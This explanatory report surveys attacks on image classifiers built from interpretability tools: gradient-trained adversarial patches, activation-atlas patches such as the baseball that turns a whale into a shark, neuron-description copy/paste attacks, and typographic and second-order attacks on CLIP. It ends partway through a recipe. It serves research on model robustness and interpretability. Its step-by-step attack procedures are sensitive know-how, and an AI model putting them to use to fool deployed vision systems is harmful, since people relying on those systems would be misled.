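# Attacks on Vision Models Derived from Feature Visualization: Atlas Patches, Feature-Level Adversaries and Copy/Paste Attacks

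## What is an adversarial patch, and what does feature visualization have to do with it?

An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs a label, such as "banana" or "toaster". An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes the classifier output a label of an attacker's choosing. The attacker can paste it into the photograph, or print it and place it in the scene before anyone takes the photograph. Feature visualization is a technique from interpretability research, which tries to find out what a neural network has learned. It produces images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. From 2019 on, a few groups of researchers used such images of a classifier's features to guess at a mistake it would make, then built an image to provoke that mistake.

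### From pixels to a label

The classifiers in the founding studies are convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Such a network is a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. "Convolutional" means that the same neurons run on every small region of the previous layer's output. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces 512 numbers at each position in the image, often for hundreds of positions. The numbers at position $(x,y)$ form the activation vector $h_{x,y}$.

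Layers at different depths respond to different things. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. They found that its early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, its middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water, and its final layers to something close to the output classes.

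The last layer gives every class $k$ a score $z_k$, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A class can gain probability if its own logit rises or if the others fall. For example, if two classes have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. That probability increases to 98% if the first logit rises to 4, or if the second drops to −2. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the network has learned about the first class, but not to an attacker who only cares about the output.

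Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A procedure called backpropagation computes how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the training program then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. With the weights frozen, backpropagation can also compute how much a slight change to each pixel would change any number inside the network. Feature visualization and most adversarial attacks depend on this calculation.

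### Optimizing the image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and change the image step by step so that some chosen quantity inside the network grows. In its basic form the quantity is a dot product,

$$\max_I \; h_{x,y}(I) \cdot v$$

where $I$ is the image and $v$ is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation vector. If $v$ has a one in a single place and zeros elsewhere, the result is an image for one neuron. Any other $v$ gives an image for a combination of neurons. The same method works on the output end, with a class's logit as the quantity to maximize. Olah and his co-authors got better-looking images from logits than from probabilities. The standard explanation is the one in the arithmetic above: it is often easier to make the other classes unlikely than to make the wanted class likely. They also mention a duller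 possibility, that softmax is simply hard to optimize through.

Run without any constraint, the procedure fails. The image fills up with noise and high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly and look like nothing, and Olah and colleagues connect these patterns closely with adversarial examples. Legible pictures need regularization, meaning extra terms or restrictions that push the image towards something natural. There are three common families:

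- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They suppress real edges along with the noise.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such handling can build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network can generate. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator.

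The trade-off in the last item is unavoidable. The more natural a picture has to look, the less of it comes from the classifier under study.

### Adversarial examples and the pixel-level patch

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the classifier output $l$ for $x + r$, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. Changes that a viewer can hardly see made AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, apply the label "ostrich" to photographs it had previously classified correctly. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits barely readable, but it got every digit wrong after changes roughly a sixteenth as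 large that were computed to make it fail.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a single weighted sum. Suppose the sum has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, yet the total grows with the number of pixels, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. The attack they built on this takes one step,

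$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the training error for image $x$ with label $y$ and weights $\theta$. On InceptionV1 (then usually called GoogLeNet) an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label.

The mere existence of a small adversarial change is poor evidence about what a trained network has learned, because untrained networks can be fooled by such changes too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from a typical input, where $d$ is the number of input values, and that a single gradient step finds one with probability of at least 95%. The proof assumes a fixed depth, layers that do not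 widen much and a smooth nonlinearity, so it does not cover the most common nonlinearity, which is not smooth.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their attack overwrites one part of the image completely and leaves the rest alone. In the notation of a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, the attacked image is

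$$x^* = x \odot (1 - m) + v \odot m$$

where the mask $m$ is one inside the patch and zero outside it, $v$ holds the patch's pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training the patch goes as follows.

1. Draw a random photograph $x$, a random position $l$ and a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale.
2. Apply the transformation to the current patch $p$ and paste it over the photograph at that position. Call the result $A(p, x, l, t)$.
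3. Run the result through the classifier and take the logarithm of the probability of the target class $\hat{y}$.
4. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the patch's pixels, and change those pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. The photograph and the network's weights stay as they are.
5. Go back to the first step with a new photograph, position and transformation.

Written as one formula, the procedure looks for

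$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The average is taken over photographs, so the patch cannot depend on any one background, and the attacker gets a single patch for all images. In the paper's best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labels a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker is placed beside the banana, the network labels the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues believe this happens because a photograph often contains several things but has only one correct label, so training rewards detecting whatever is most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They report no experiment that isolates this cause.

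The patch formula optimizes an input for a class by gradient steps, as feature visualization does, and its random rotations and rescalings are the same technique as transformation robustness. A pixel-level patch is therefore closely related to a feature visualization of the target class, except that it has to work in a corner of someone else's picture and its objective doesn't reward legibility to humans.

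### The vocabulary of attacks

An attack is *targeted* if the attacker chooses the class the network must output, and *untargeted* if any wrong class will do. A patch is *universal* if it works on any image, and *class-universal* if it works on any image of one source class, such as bees.

A *disguised* patch is one that, seen alone, looks like something other than the target class. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) count a patch as disguised if the attacked network, given only the patch, does not output the target class. This test is convenient, but a person might disagree with the network about what the patch looks like. Brown's group had already made a version of their patch that resembled a tie-dyed peace sign and kept much of its effectiveness, but the 2021 paper's table of earlier attacks does not list their attack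 as disguised.

In a *copy/paste* attack, the attacker pastes one natural image into another and the classifier makes an unexpected error. In an example from Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, the network outputs "fly" when a picture of a traffic light is pasted onto a photograph of a bee. The attacker has much less freedom than with a patch, since the pasted image must show a real thing and the attacker can't tune its pixels, but the error can be described in ordinary words.

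### Using an interpretation to predict a failure

A pixel-level patch has no such description. When Casper, Nadeau and colleagues trained one to make a network classify bees as flies, they got high-frequency patterns without any coherent object. Studying the patch gives no hint of what else might fool that network. This limitation applies only to what a person can learn about a particular network, although Goodfellow's weighted sum did teach researchers something about neural networks in general.

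In a follow-up paper, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out that even when an optimized patch shows something recognizable, the network may be reacting to a hidden pattern in it. They add that deployed systems mostly fail on unusual natural features, which synthetic patches do not resemble.

This report examines the idea that if an interpretation of a network is right, a person should be able to use it to predict a failure and then produce that failure with ordinary objects. People can easily invent an interpretation for almost any picture of a network's features, but a prediction about an image the network has not yet classified can turn out false. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that an attacker can use knowledge of how a model works to look for its weak points, and a developer can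 do the same to repair them.

Researchers have taken three main routes from an interpretation to an attack:

- With an activation atlas, a map of feature visualizations, a person compares two classes by eye and picks an object to paste.
- With an image generator, an optimizer adjusts the generator's internal values in place of raw pixels, so that the patch shows features which a person can describe and then match with a natural object.
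- With SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), a program takes over the matching and searches a large set of natural images for those whose activations resemble the generated patches'.

Supporters of such attacks have made two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a person with a good picture of the network finds failures with less computation or labour than gradient search or ordinary red-teaming, in which testers try inputs without looking inside the network. The second is that a failure found this way helps a person understand the network and foresee further failures. The atlas work gives a reason to consider the claims separately, because Carter and colleagues conceded that pixel-level patches work far more reliably than theirs, but valued their own because people had devised them from an understanding of the model.

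These attacks were tested on old networks, so their success rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. The atlas patches attacked InceptionV1, from 2014, and the generator work mainly attacked ResNet50, published in 2016. The underlying weakness persists in later models, though. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch for infrared images that makes CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, label people as zebras, giraffes or frisbees, in one case with 92% confidence.

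Feature visualization has transferred less well to other networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) finds that earlier methods gave few interpretable pictures for networks larger than the VGG family, including ResNets. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) likewise describes current methods as often producing unrecognizable images full of repeated patterns. Both works propose remedies, but anyone repeating the atlas experiment on a newer network must first get interpretable pictures, which was fairly easy with InceptionV1 in 2019.

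## How did activation atlases lead to patches that flip a classification?

Feature visualization needs a direction to visualize, and a layer of 512 neurons has far more directions than anyone could look through. Visualizing one neuron at a time is more manageable but shows less, because a network rarely uses a neuron in isolation. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal much less about English than common words do. Their activation atlas shows the "words", the combinations of neurons that real photographs produce, on a single map. They found their patches by studying atlases limited to two classes at a time.

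### Building the map

An atlas covers one layer of the network. For InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues built it like this:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network as far as the chosen layer. From each image, keep the activation vector at one random position, away from the edges. At the middle layer mixed4c this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Reduce each list to two numbers, its coordinates on a flat map. The algorithms for this, UMAP and t-SNE, try to put similar vectors close together.
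3. Lay a grid over the map and average all the vectors that fall in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualization of each average and put it in its cell as an icon.

Carter and colleagues found that a smaller sample of 100,000 vectors was usually enough. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method with their toolkit, Lucid, uses that number. It has a grid of 20 by 20 cells and skips any cell that holds ten vectors or fewer.

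The fourth step does not use the plain dot product of basic feature visualization. A dot product grows when the image's activation vector $h_{x,y}$ points in the same direction as the cell's average $v$, but it also grows when $h_{x,y}$ is merely long. To give direction more weight, the authors multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

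$$(h_{x,y} \cdot v)\left(\frac{h_{x,y} \cdot v}{\|h_{x,y}\|\,\|v\|}\right)^{n} = \frac{(h_{x,y} \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h_{x,y}\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the cell's average is $(1, 1)$. One candidate image produces the activations $(10, 0)$ and another produces $(4, 4)$. Their dot products are 10 and 8, so the plain objective ranks the first image higher, although it activates only one of the two neurons. With $n = 4$, the power used in the notebook, the scores become 2.5 and 8, and the second image ranks higher. The researchers also "whiten" the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary about equally in every direction. Whitening improved the pictures, but they say they do not yet fully understand why.

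The atlas for mixed4c, about halfway through the network, has animal heads in one corner. Below them come fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. Text and people are on the other side, and fruit has its own region, sorted mostly by colour. The icons in the water region show no animals, but the activations there support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore". The network evidently uses an object's surroundings as evidence for what the object is, so an attacker might change the label by changing the surroundings.

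### Which class does a feature support?

To find out which classes an icon supports, Carter and colleagues used a simple form of attribution from Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The attribution of the activation vector at position $(x,y)$ to class $c$ is

$$a_c = h_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{h_{x,y}} z_c$$

where $z_c$ is the class's logit. The gradient lists how fast the logit would rise if each neuron fired slightly more. The formula multiplies each of those rates by how strongly the neuron is firing now, and adds up the products.

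As an invented example, suppose a layer has three neurons, which respond to water, shiny metal and clear tubes, and we want to know how one activation vector affects the scores for the classes "snorkel" and "scuba diver".

| | Water | Shiny metal | Clear tube | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Gradient of the "snorkel" logit | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.9 |
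| Gradient of the "scuba diver" logit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 + 1.8 + 0.1 = 3.4 |

The vector raises both logits, but it raises the one for "scuba diver" by 1.5 more. Water adds 1.5 to each logit, so it doesn't affect which is higher. Shiny metal favours "scuba diver" by 2.2, while the tube favours "snorkel" by 0.7. Pasting in something shiny and metallic should therefore help change the classification from "snorkel" to "scuba diver". Under softmax, the ratio between two classes' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so an extra 1.5 multiplies that ratio by about 4.5.

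How reliable these numbers are depends on the layer. The logits are a linear function of mixed5b, the last layer before them, so the formula is exact for that layer. Earlier layers have nonlinear steps between them and the output, so the formula gives only a linear approximation. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* describes a known problem with local gradients. Where the output flattens out near the input, the gradient is zero and the attribution misses features that matter. Using logits avoids the flattening that softmax causes, but not flattening inside the network.

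*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also raises a more basic doubt. If the effect of one neuron depends on what others are doing, there may be no correct way to divide the output among them. The paper treats this as a lesser problem for high-level features near the output than for pixels. InceptionV1 also contains max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the ordinary gradient credits that value and ignores the rest. This made the attributions noisy, so the paper instead spreads the credit among the inputs in proportion to their activations. Carter and colleagues kept this change.

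Each cell of the atlas shows the average attribution of the vectors in it. In early layers these averages are very small and the top class is close to arbitrary, because a simple texture without its context is weak evidence for any class. Later layers are therefore more useful for planning an attack.

### Setting two classes side by side

The first comparison in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, between "fireboat" and "streetcar", did not lead to an attack. In the layer mixed4d, the evidence for "fireboat" falls into clusters that show windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than it supports "fireboat". The classes differ mostly in their backgrounds, with water behind fireboats and buildings behind streetcars. The paper illustrates this with a couple of ImageNet photographs.

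To isolate such differences, they made a *class activation atlas*, which keeps only the vectors relevant to a given class. They selected these vectors in two ways. Filtering by rank keeps a vector only if it supports that class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps any vector that supports the class strongly, even if it supports another class more. For example, fish often appear in photographs of snorkelling and count towards "snorkel", but they may count even more towards another class, in which case only filtering by magnitude could keep their vectors.

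For their comparisons, the authors filtered by magnitude. A strict filter by rank would have hidden two of the three features they later exploited in attacks, because those features have their strongest attribution to unrelated classes, "steam locomotive" for one and "baseball" for the other.

The comparison view shows the vectors for two classes in one picture. An icon's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE arranges the icons vertically so that similar ones sit together. The vector in the invented example would appear 1.5 units towards the "scuba diver" side. Icons far to either side are more promising for an attacker than those near the middle, which support both classes about equally. An object that resembles a middle icon should do little to change which class the model predicts.

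### Three objects that changed the label

In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the snorkel side shows clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The diver side shows shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, and this last icon is also strongly attributed to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues pasted something that resembled the icon into an ImageNet photograph of a snorkel, which pushed the classification towards "scuba diver". They concluded that the network seems to reuse its locomotive detectors to recognize divers' air tanks, which snorkellers don't carry.

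*Activation Atlas* uses the term "multi-use" features for detectors that respond to very different things that happen to look alike. The idea is close to that of the "poly-semantic" neurons in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which respond to a mixture of ideas such as cats and cars. However, a multi-use feature in an atlas is an average over many vectors rather than a single neuron, and the things it responds to must look alike, which is not required of a poly-semantic neuron. An attacker can exploit this similarity by looking at the feature's icon, thinking of an everyday object with the same appearance and pasting that object into an image.

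The second and best-known case involves the class atlas for "great white shark". Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* says this atlas shows the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball. According to the announcement, one detector responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. When the researchers added a small picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the top label became "baseball".

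Attribution offers a simple explanation for this second change. In another invented example, suppose the photograph starts with logits of 10 for "grey whale", 8 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball". The shark's logit starts high because the photograph is full of water. Suppose also that every position the ball covers adds 1 to the shark's logit and 2 to the baseball's. With three positions covered, the shark leads with 11, against 10 for the whale and 6 for the baseball. The shared feature supports "baseball" more strongly, so the baseball overtakes the shark once the ball covers more than eight positions. The comparison view doesn't show this, because it plots only the gap between the two classes being compared, so the attacker has to find the right size by trial.

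The third case differs because the patch shows noodles, which don't look like a wok. In the comparison of "frying pan" with "wok", the wok side includes icons that look like noodles and have a strong attribution to "carbonara". Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more pictures of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles, but they report no count. In their example, an inset of noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores of their source classes. They had some reason to expect this, because the noodle icons were nearer the middle of the comparison view, where the difference in attribution is smaller.

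OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a post by Olah and Schubert, two of the article's authors, calls the noodles the more interesting failure. The network had picked up on something that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it, which they consider structurally similar to the errors behind unfair or biased models. More photographs of noodles in frying pans should weaken this error. It is less obvious what new photographs would fix the baseball error by getting a network to tell stitching from teeth.

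### How often the patches worked

Because single photographs can mislead, the group also pasted patches into 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class. They describe "ten sample patches", which most likely means ten for each of the three class pairs, since the heading refers to dozens and each set includes the patch from the worked example. The patches changed the label to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. When the group chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2.

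Success rates vary widely between patches. According to OpenAI, noodles in the corner fool the network 45% of the time, while some of the patches that exploit an overloaded detector succeed up to 93% of the time. If the overall rate is no better than one in two, other patches must have done much worse.

Choosing the best corner helps surprisingly little. If a patch had a 40% chance of working in each corner and the four chances were independent, at least one corner would work in 87% of images, even without any choice of size. The observed rate of about 50% suggests that success depends mostly on the photograph, and that a patch that fails in one corner usually fails in the others too. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, tested patch placement exhaustively on ImageNet validation images, with more than 150 million runs of a classifier.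 They found "hot-spots" where a patch covering as little as 2% of the image causes a confident error. An attacker who could place a baseball anywhere in the image, not just in a corner, might therefore do better than the best-corner figure, although nobody has reported that test for the atlas patches.

Carter and colleagues also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, because a patch can change the label merely by covering part of the image. If "great white shark" is already the runner-up for a photograph of a grey whale, hiding part of the whale may be enough to put the shark first, whatever the patch shows. Noise hides just as much but depicts nothing, so any advantage the baseball patch has over noise must come from what the picture contains.

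The noise control can't show that the patch's contents matter for the proposed reason. Noise differs from a baseball in many ways, including that a baseball is a clear, solid object. Another object that the atlas doesn't suggest, such as an orange, might draw evidence away from the whale just as well, and only a control with unrelated natural pictures could rule this out. It would be a little surprising if an orange produced "great white shark" so reliably out of 1,000 classes, but much less so if the shark was already the runner-up. The noise patch also can't show which part of the baseball changes the classification. A plain white ball without stitching would directly test the idea about teeth and gums.

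### What the atlas misses

The success rates are for patches that people had picked because they looked promising. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison between classes reveals such a patch, that some icons have little or no effect when someone pastes in a matching object, and that they tested only one model. They expected a different approach to be better for finding patches systematically. They claim that the atlas revealed these patches before anyone knew to look for them.

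The atlas shows only activations that occurred in the sample. Because the sample came from the training images, the atlas omits features that fire only on unusual inputs, which an attacker would want to know about. It also doesn't show what happens when features combine in new ways, as with a baseball floating next to a whale, which few ImageNet photographs can show. The atlas showed that baseballs and sharks share a feature and that a water background supports the shark classification, but a person had to think of combining the two.

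The map also depends on the layout method and its settings. UMAP and t-SNE can lay out the same vectors differently, and each is sensitive to its own parameters. A badly chosen grid size can hide an important feature by averaging it with others. Carter and colleagues preferred t-SNE for single classes because it gave better results, and they suspect this is because the vectors are sparser there. They also tried several methods that avoid the flat map by clustering the vectors directly, such as k-means, but found the resulting icons less interpretable, a judgement they call subjective. The horizontal axis of the comparison view is more dependable than the rest because it comes from attribution, not the layout.

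There is no way to line up two atlases. Similar features appear in unrelated positions from one layer's atlas to the next, and the authors found it hard to learn anything from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. A developer who retrained InceptionV1 to fix the baseball error could make a new atlas in minutes to hours, but would have to search it from scratch for the feature. Pasting the baseball into the whale photographs again would be a quicker check.

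## Can attacks be read off single neurons or learned features?

An activation atlas shows combinations of neurons, and a person has to search it by eye. Other researchers went back to single neurons because a program can describe those in words. They found a handful of working attacks, mostly by trial and error on individual photographs. A later method for the image-and-text model CLIP lets the attacker choose the two classes in advance, but most of the images it produces don't fool the model.

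### From a description to a pasted object

Neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet have a simple connection to the output. The network averages each neuron's activation over all positions in the image, and a class's logit is a weighted sum of these averages:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_n w_{c,n}\,\bar{a}_n$$

Here $\bar{a}_n$ is the average activation of neuron $n$, $w_{c,n}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. If the weight is large and positive, whatever makes the neuron fire counts as evidence for the class, even if it has nothing to do with the class. This suggests a recipe:

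1. Describe what makes the neuron fire.
2. Look up the classes for which it has a large weight, and find one that doesn't fit part of the description.
3. Paste an object that does fit that part into a photograph of something else, and see whether the label changes.

Suppose the layer has 49 positions and a pasted object makes the neuron fire at strength 10 in five of them. Its average activation across the layer rises by about 1, so a class with a weight of 0.5 gains about 0.5 on its logit. If the object covers 20 positions, the class gains about 2. Small objects may therefore fail even when the description is right.

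Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the first step for a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". They used a set of images in which annotators had marked 1,105 concepts. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they selected the pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then looked for a concept that covered the same pixels. They measured the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels covered by both the neuron and the concept divided by the number covered by either.

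An earlier method, NetDissect, labels each neuron with the single concept that has the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas instead combine concepts into logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to try, so their program keeps the ten best, extends each by one concept, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. NetDissect labels one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula, with an IoU of 0.17, shows that the neuron fires for sports fields in general, except football fields.

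Across all neurons, the average IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. That is a 68% improvement, but the fit is still loose. If the formula and the neuron covered equally large areas, an IoU of 0.099 would mean they shared only 18% of each. Such a formula is therefore only a hint, and an attacker would need to rely on the pasting test.

Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. An attacker would look first at the second group, but a formula that seems arbitrary can describe a real visual pattern. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which the annotators had no label.

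### What the hand-made attacks showed

The rails neuron fits one of the attacks in the paper, in which a cradle pasted into a street scene changes the label to "fire escape". In another, washing machines on a forest path change the label to "viaduct". A third uses a neuron that contributes to "clean room" but also detects ice and igloos, and putting an igloo in a corridor changes the label from "corridor" to "clean room". The fourth switches off a neuron that fires for water that isn't blue and is one of the main contributors to "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph blue, the label changed to "grotto".

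Mu and Andreas tried the edited images on three other networks trained on the same scenes, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The blue water fooled many of the models, which they take as a sign of bias in the training data. The igloo did not work across models, so they consider it a quirk of the original network. This comparison takes little work, and it would have been useful for the atlas patches, where OpenAI's researchers had to guess which errors came from the data.

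In the three attacks that paste in an object, Mu and Andreas varied the object's size and position. When the object was too small, the original label usually survived, as expected from the averaging in the last layer. When it was large enough, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so. The washing machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct". Mu and Andreas tested individual scenes and, unlike Carter and colleagues, gave no success rate over a large set of photographs.

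Formulas can only contain concepts that annotators have already marked. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this restriction with a program called MILAN, which describes neurons in ordinary language. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions where it fires, and looks for the description $d$ that maximizes

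$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of marked regions. The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions with $d$. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any neuron, and the authors set $\lambda$ to 0.2. Suppose that, for one neuron, "objects" has a probability of 4% and "dog noses" 2%, but that across all neurons people write "objects" 10% of the time and "dog noses" 0.01% of the time. The scores are then about −2.8 and −2.1, so the program picks "dog noses". To estimate both probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected 60,000 descriptions of some 20,000 neurons in seven networks.

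The researchers also used written descriptions to find promising neurons automatically. They ranked the neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-18 by how far apart in meaning the words in each neuron's description were. The description of one high-ranking neuron mentioned both animals and vehicles, and the neuron strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers picked three photographs that showed neither animals nor vehicles and pasted in objects that fit the description. In their main example, pasting in a military vehicle changes the label to "amphibian", which they describe as completely unrelated to the pasted object.

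That example is weak evidence that the network confuses animals with vehicles. In ImageNet's class list, "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle, and frogs have their own classes. A network that labels a military vehicle "amphibian" has confused two kinds of vehicle, which is a much more ordinary mistake. The attack still worked, because an object chosen from a neuron's description changed the label of the whole photograph.

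MILAN's descriptions can also leave out the part that an attacker needs, and a neuron looks harmless when its description mentions only one of the things it detects. MILAN missed the cupcakes when describing a neuron that fires for dog faces and cupcakes. It described another neuron as "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects".

### Why these searches are hard to aim

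In a table of earlier attacks, Casper and colleagues mark both groups' work as neither targeted nor universal. This is a little harsh on Mu and Andreas, who could start from a class and list the neurons that contribute most to it. But their attack then depended on one of those neurons having an exploitable quirk. If all the top neurons for "clean room" had detected only clean rooms, Mu and Andreas would have had nothing to paste.

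A bigger problem is that neither method takes the source class into account. A neuron's weights show how much it adds to "clean room", but not whether that is enough to beat "corridor" in a typical photograph of a corridor. Casper and colleagues note that Hernandez and colleagues made each attack for a single source image, and Casper and colleagues used the same images when they later reproduced the attacks automatically. An attack on one photograph may depend on the source class having only a small lead in that photograph.

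Mu and Andreas warn against treating an explanation of a neuron as causal proof that the model encodes a concept, or the lack of an explanation as proof that it doesn't. A concept spread over many neurons may not appear in the description of any single neuron.

### CLIP and the written label

The best-known attack associated with neuron research requires only handwritten text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, the team examined the neurons using feature visualizations and the images that activated each neuron most. A "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. By making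 it fire, the researchers could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten text often fool CLIP too. In the most famous case, CLIP classifies an apple with the word "iPod" written on it as an iPod.

It is less clear that a picture of a neuron gave anyone the idea. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that the model was learning to read. He proposed typographic attacks as a research direction after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then tested them. Anyone who knows that CLIP reads can think of writing "iPod" on an apple without looking at any neurons. The dollar signs better show what the neurons add, since an attacker who knew only that CLIP reads would more likely have written "piggy bank".

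Hernandez and colleagues tested whether neuron descriptions could help repair this kind of flaw. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. The network's accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random, usually wrong, labels in the corner, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. MILAN identified 300 of 1,024 neurons as related to text. Deleting just 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the misleading text. Deleting neurons without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the misleading test images to decide how many neurons to delete, and the gain was 3.1 points when they decided without those images. This is better evidence for the descriptions than the pasted vehicle, because the experiment includes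 a control that differs only in not using the descriptions.

### Starting from the two classes

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found a way to choose both classes first. They studied a version of CLIP built on a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, computes a vector for each, and gathers the information for its output in one extra vector, the class token. The neurons they studied have almost no direct effect on the output. Switching one off also reveals little, because other neurons encode the same concept and compensate.

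The authors therefore trace what a neuron contributes by way of the later attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches. They call this the neuron's second-order effect:

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\, a_i^h(I)\,\big(P\,W^h w_n\big)$$

The sum runs over all later heads $h$ and all patches $i$, including the class token. Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation on patch $i$, and $a_i^h$ is the attention weight from the class token to that patch in head $h$. The vector in the large brackets depends only on the network's weights. In it, $w_n$ is the neuron's output weight vector, $W^h$ is the transformation that head $h$ applies to it, and $P$ maps the result to the output. A single direction $r_n$, scaled for each image, approximates the whole effect well. That direction lies in CLIP's shared image-text space, so words can describe it.

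Let $v$ be CLIP's vector for the target class's name minus its vector for the source class's name. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Write each neuron's $r_n$ as a weighted sum of a few word vectors, chosen from the 30,000 most common English words. One neuron's words include "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car, which hints at a way to confuse ships with cars.
2. Select the 100 neurons whose directions have the largest dot product with $v$, positive or negative.
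3. Score each word $j$ by $\sum_n \gamma_{j,n}\,(v \cdot r_n)$, where $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the word's weight in neuron $n$. Remove synonyms of the target class and keep the 25 best words.
4. Have a language model write image descriptions that combine these words with the source class, and have an image generator draw them.

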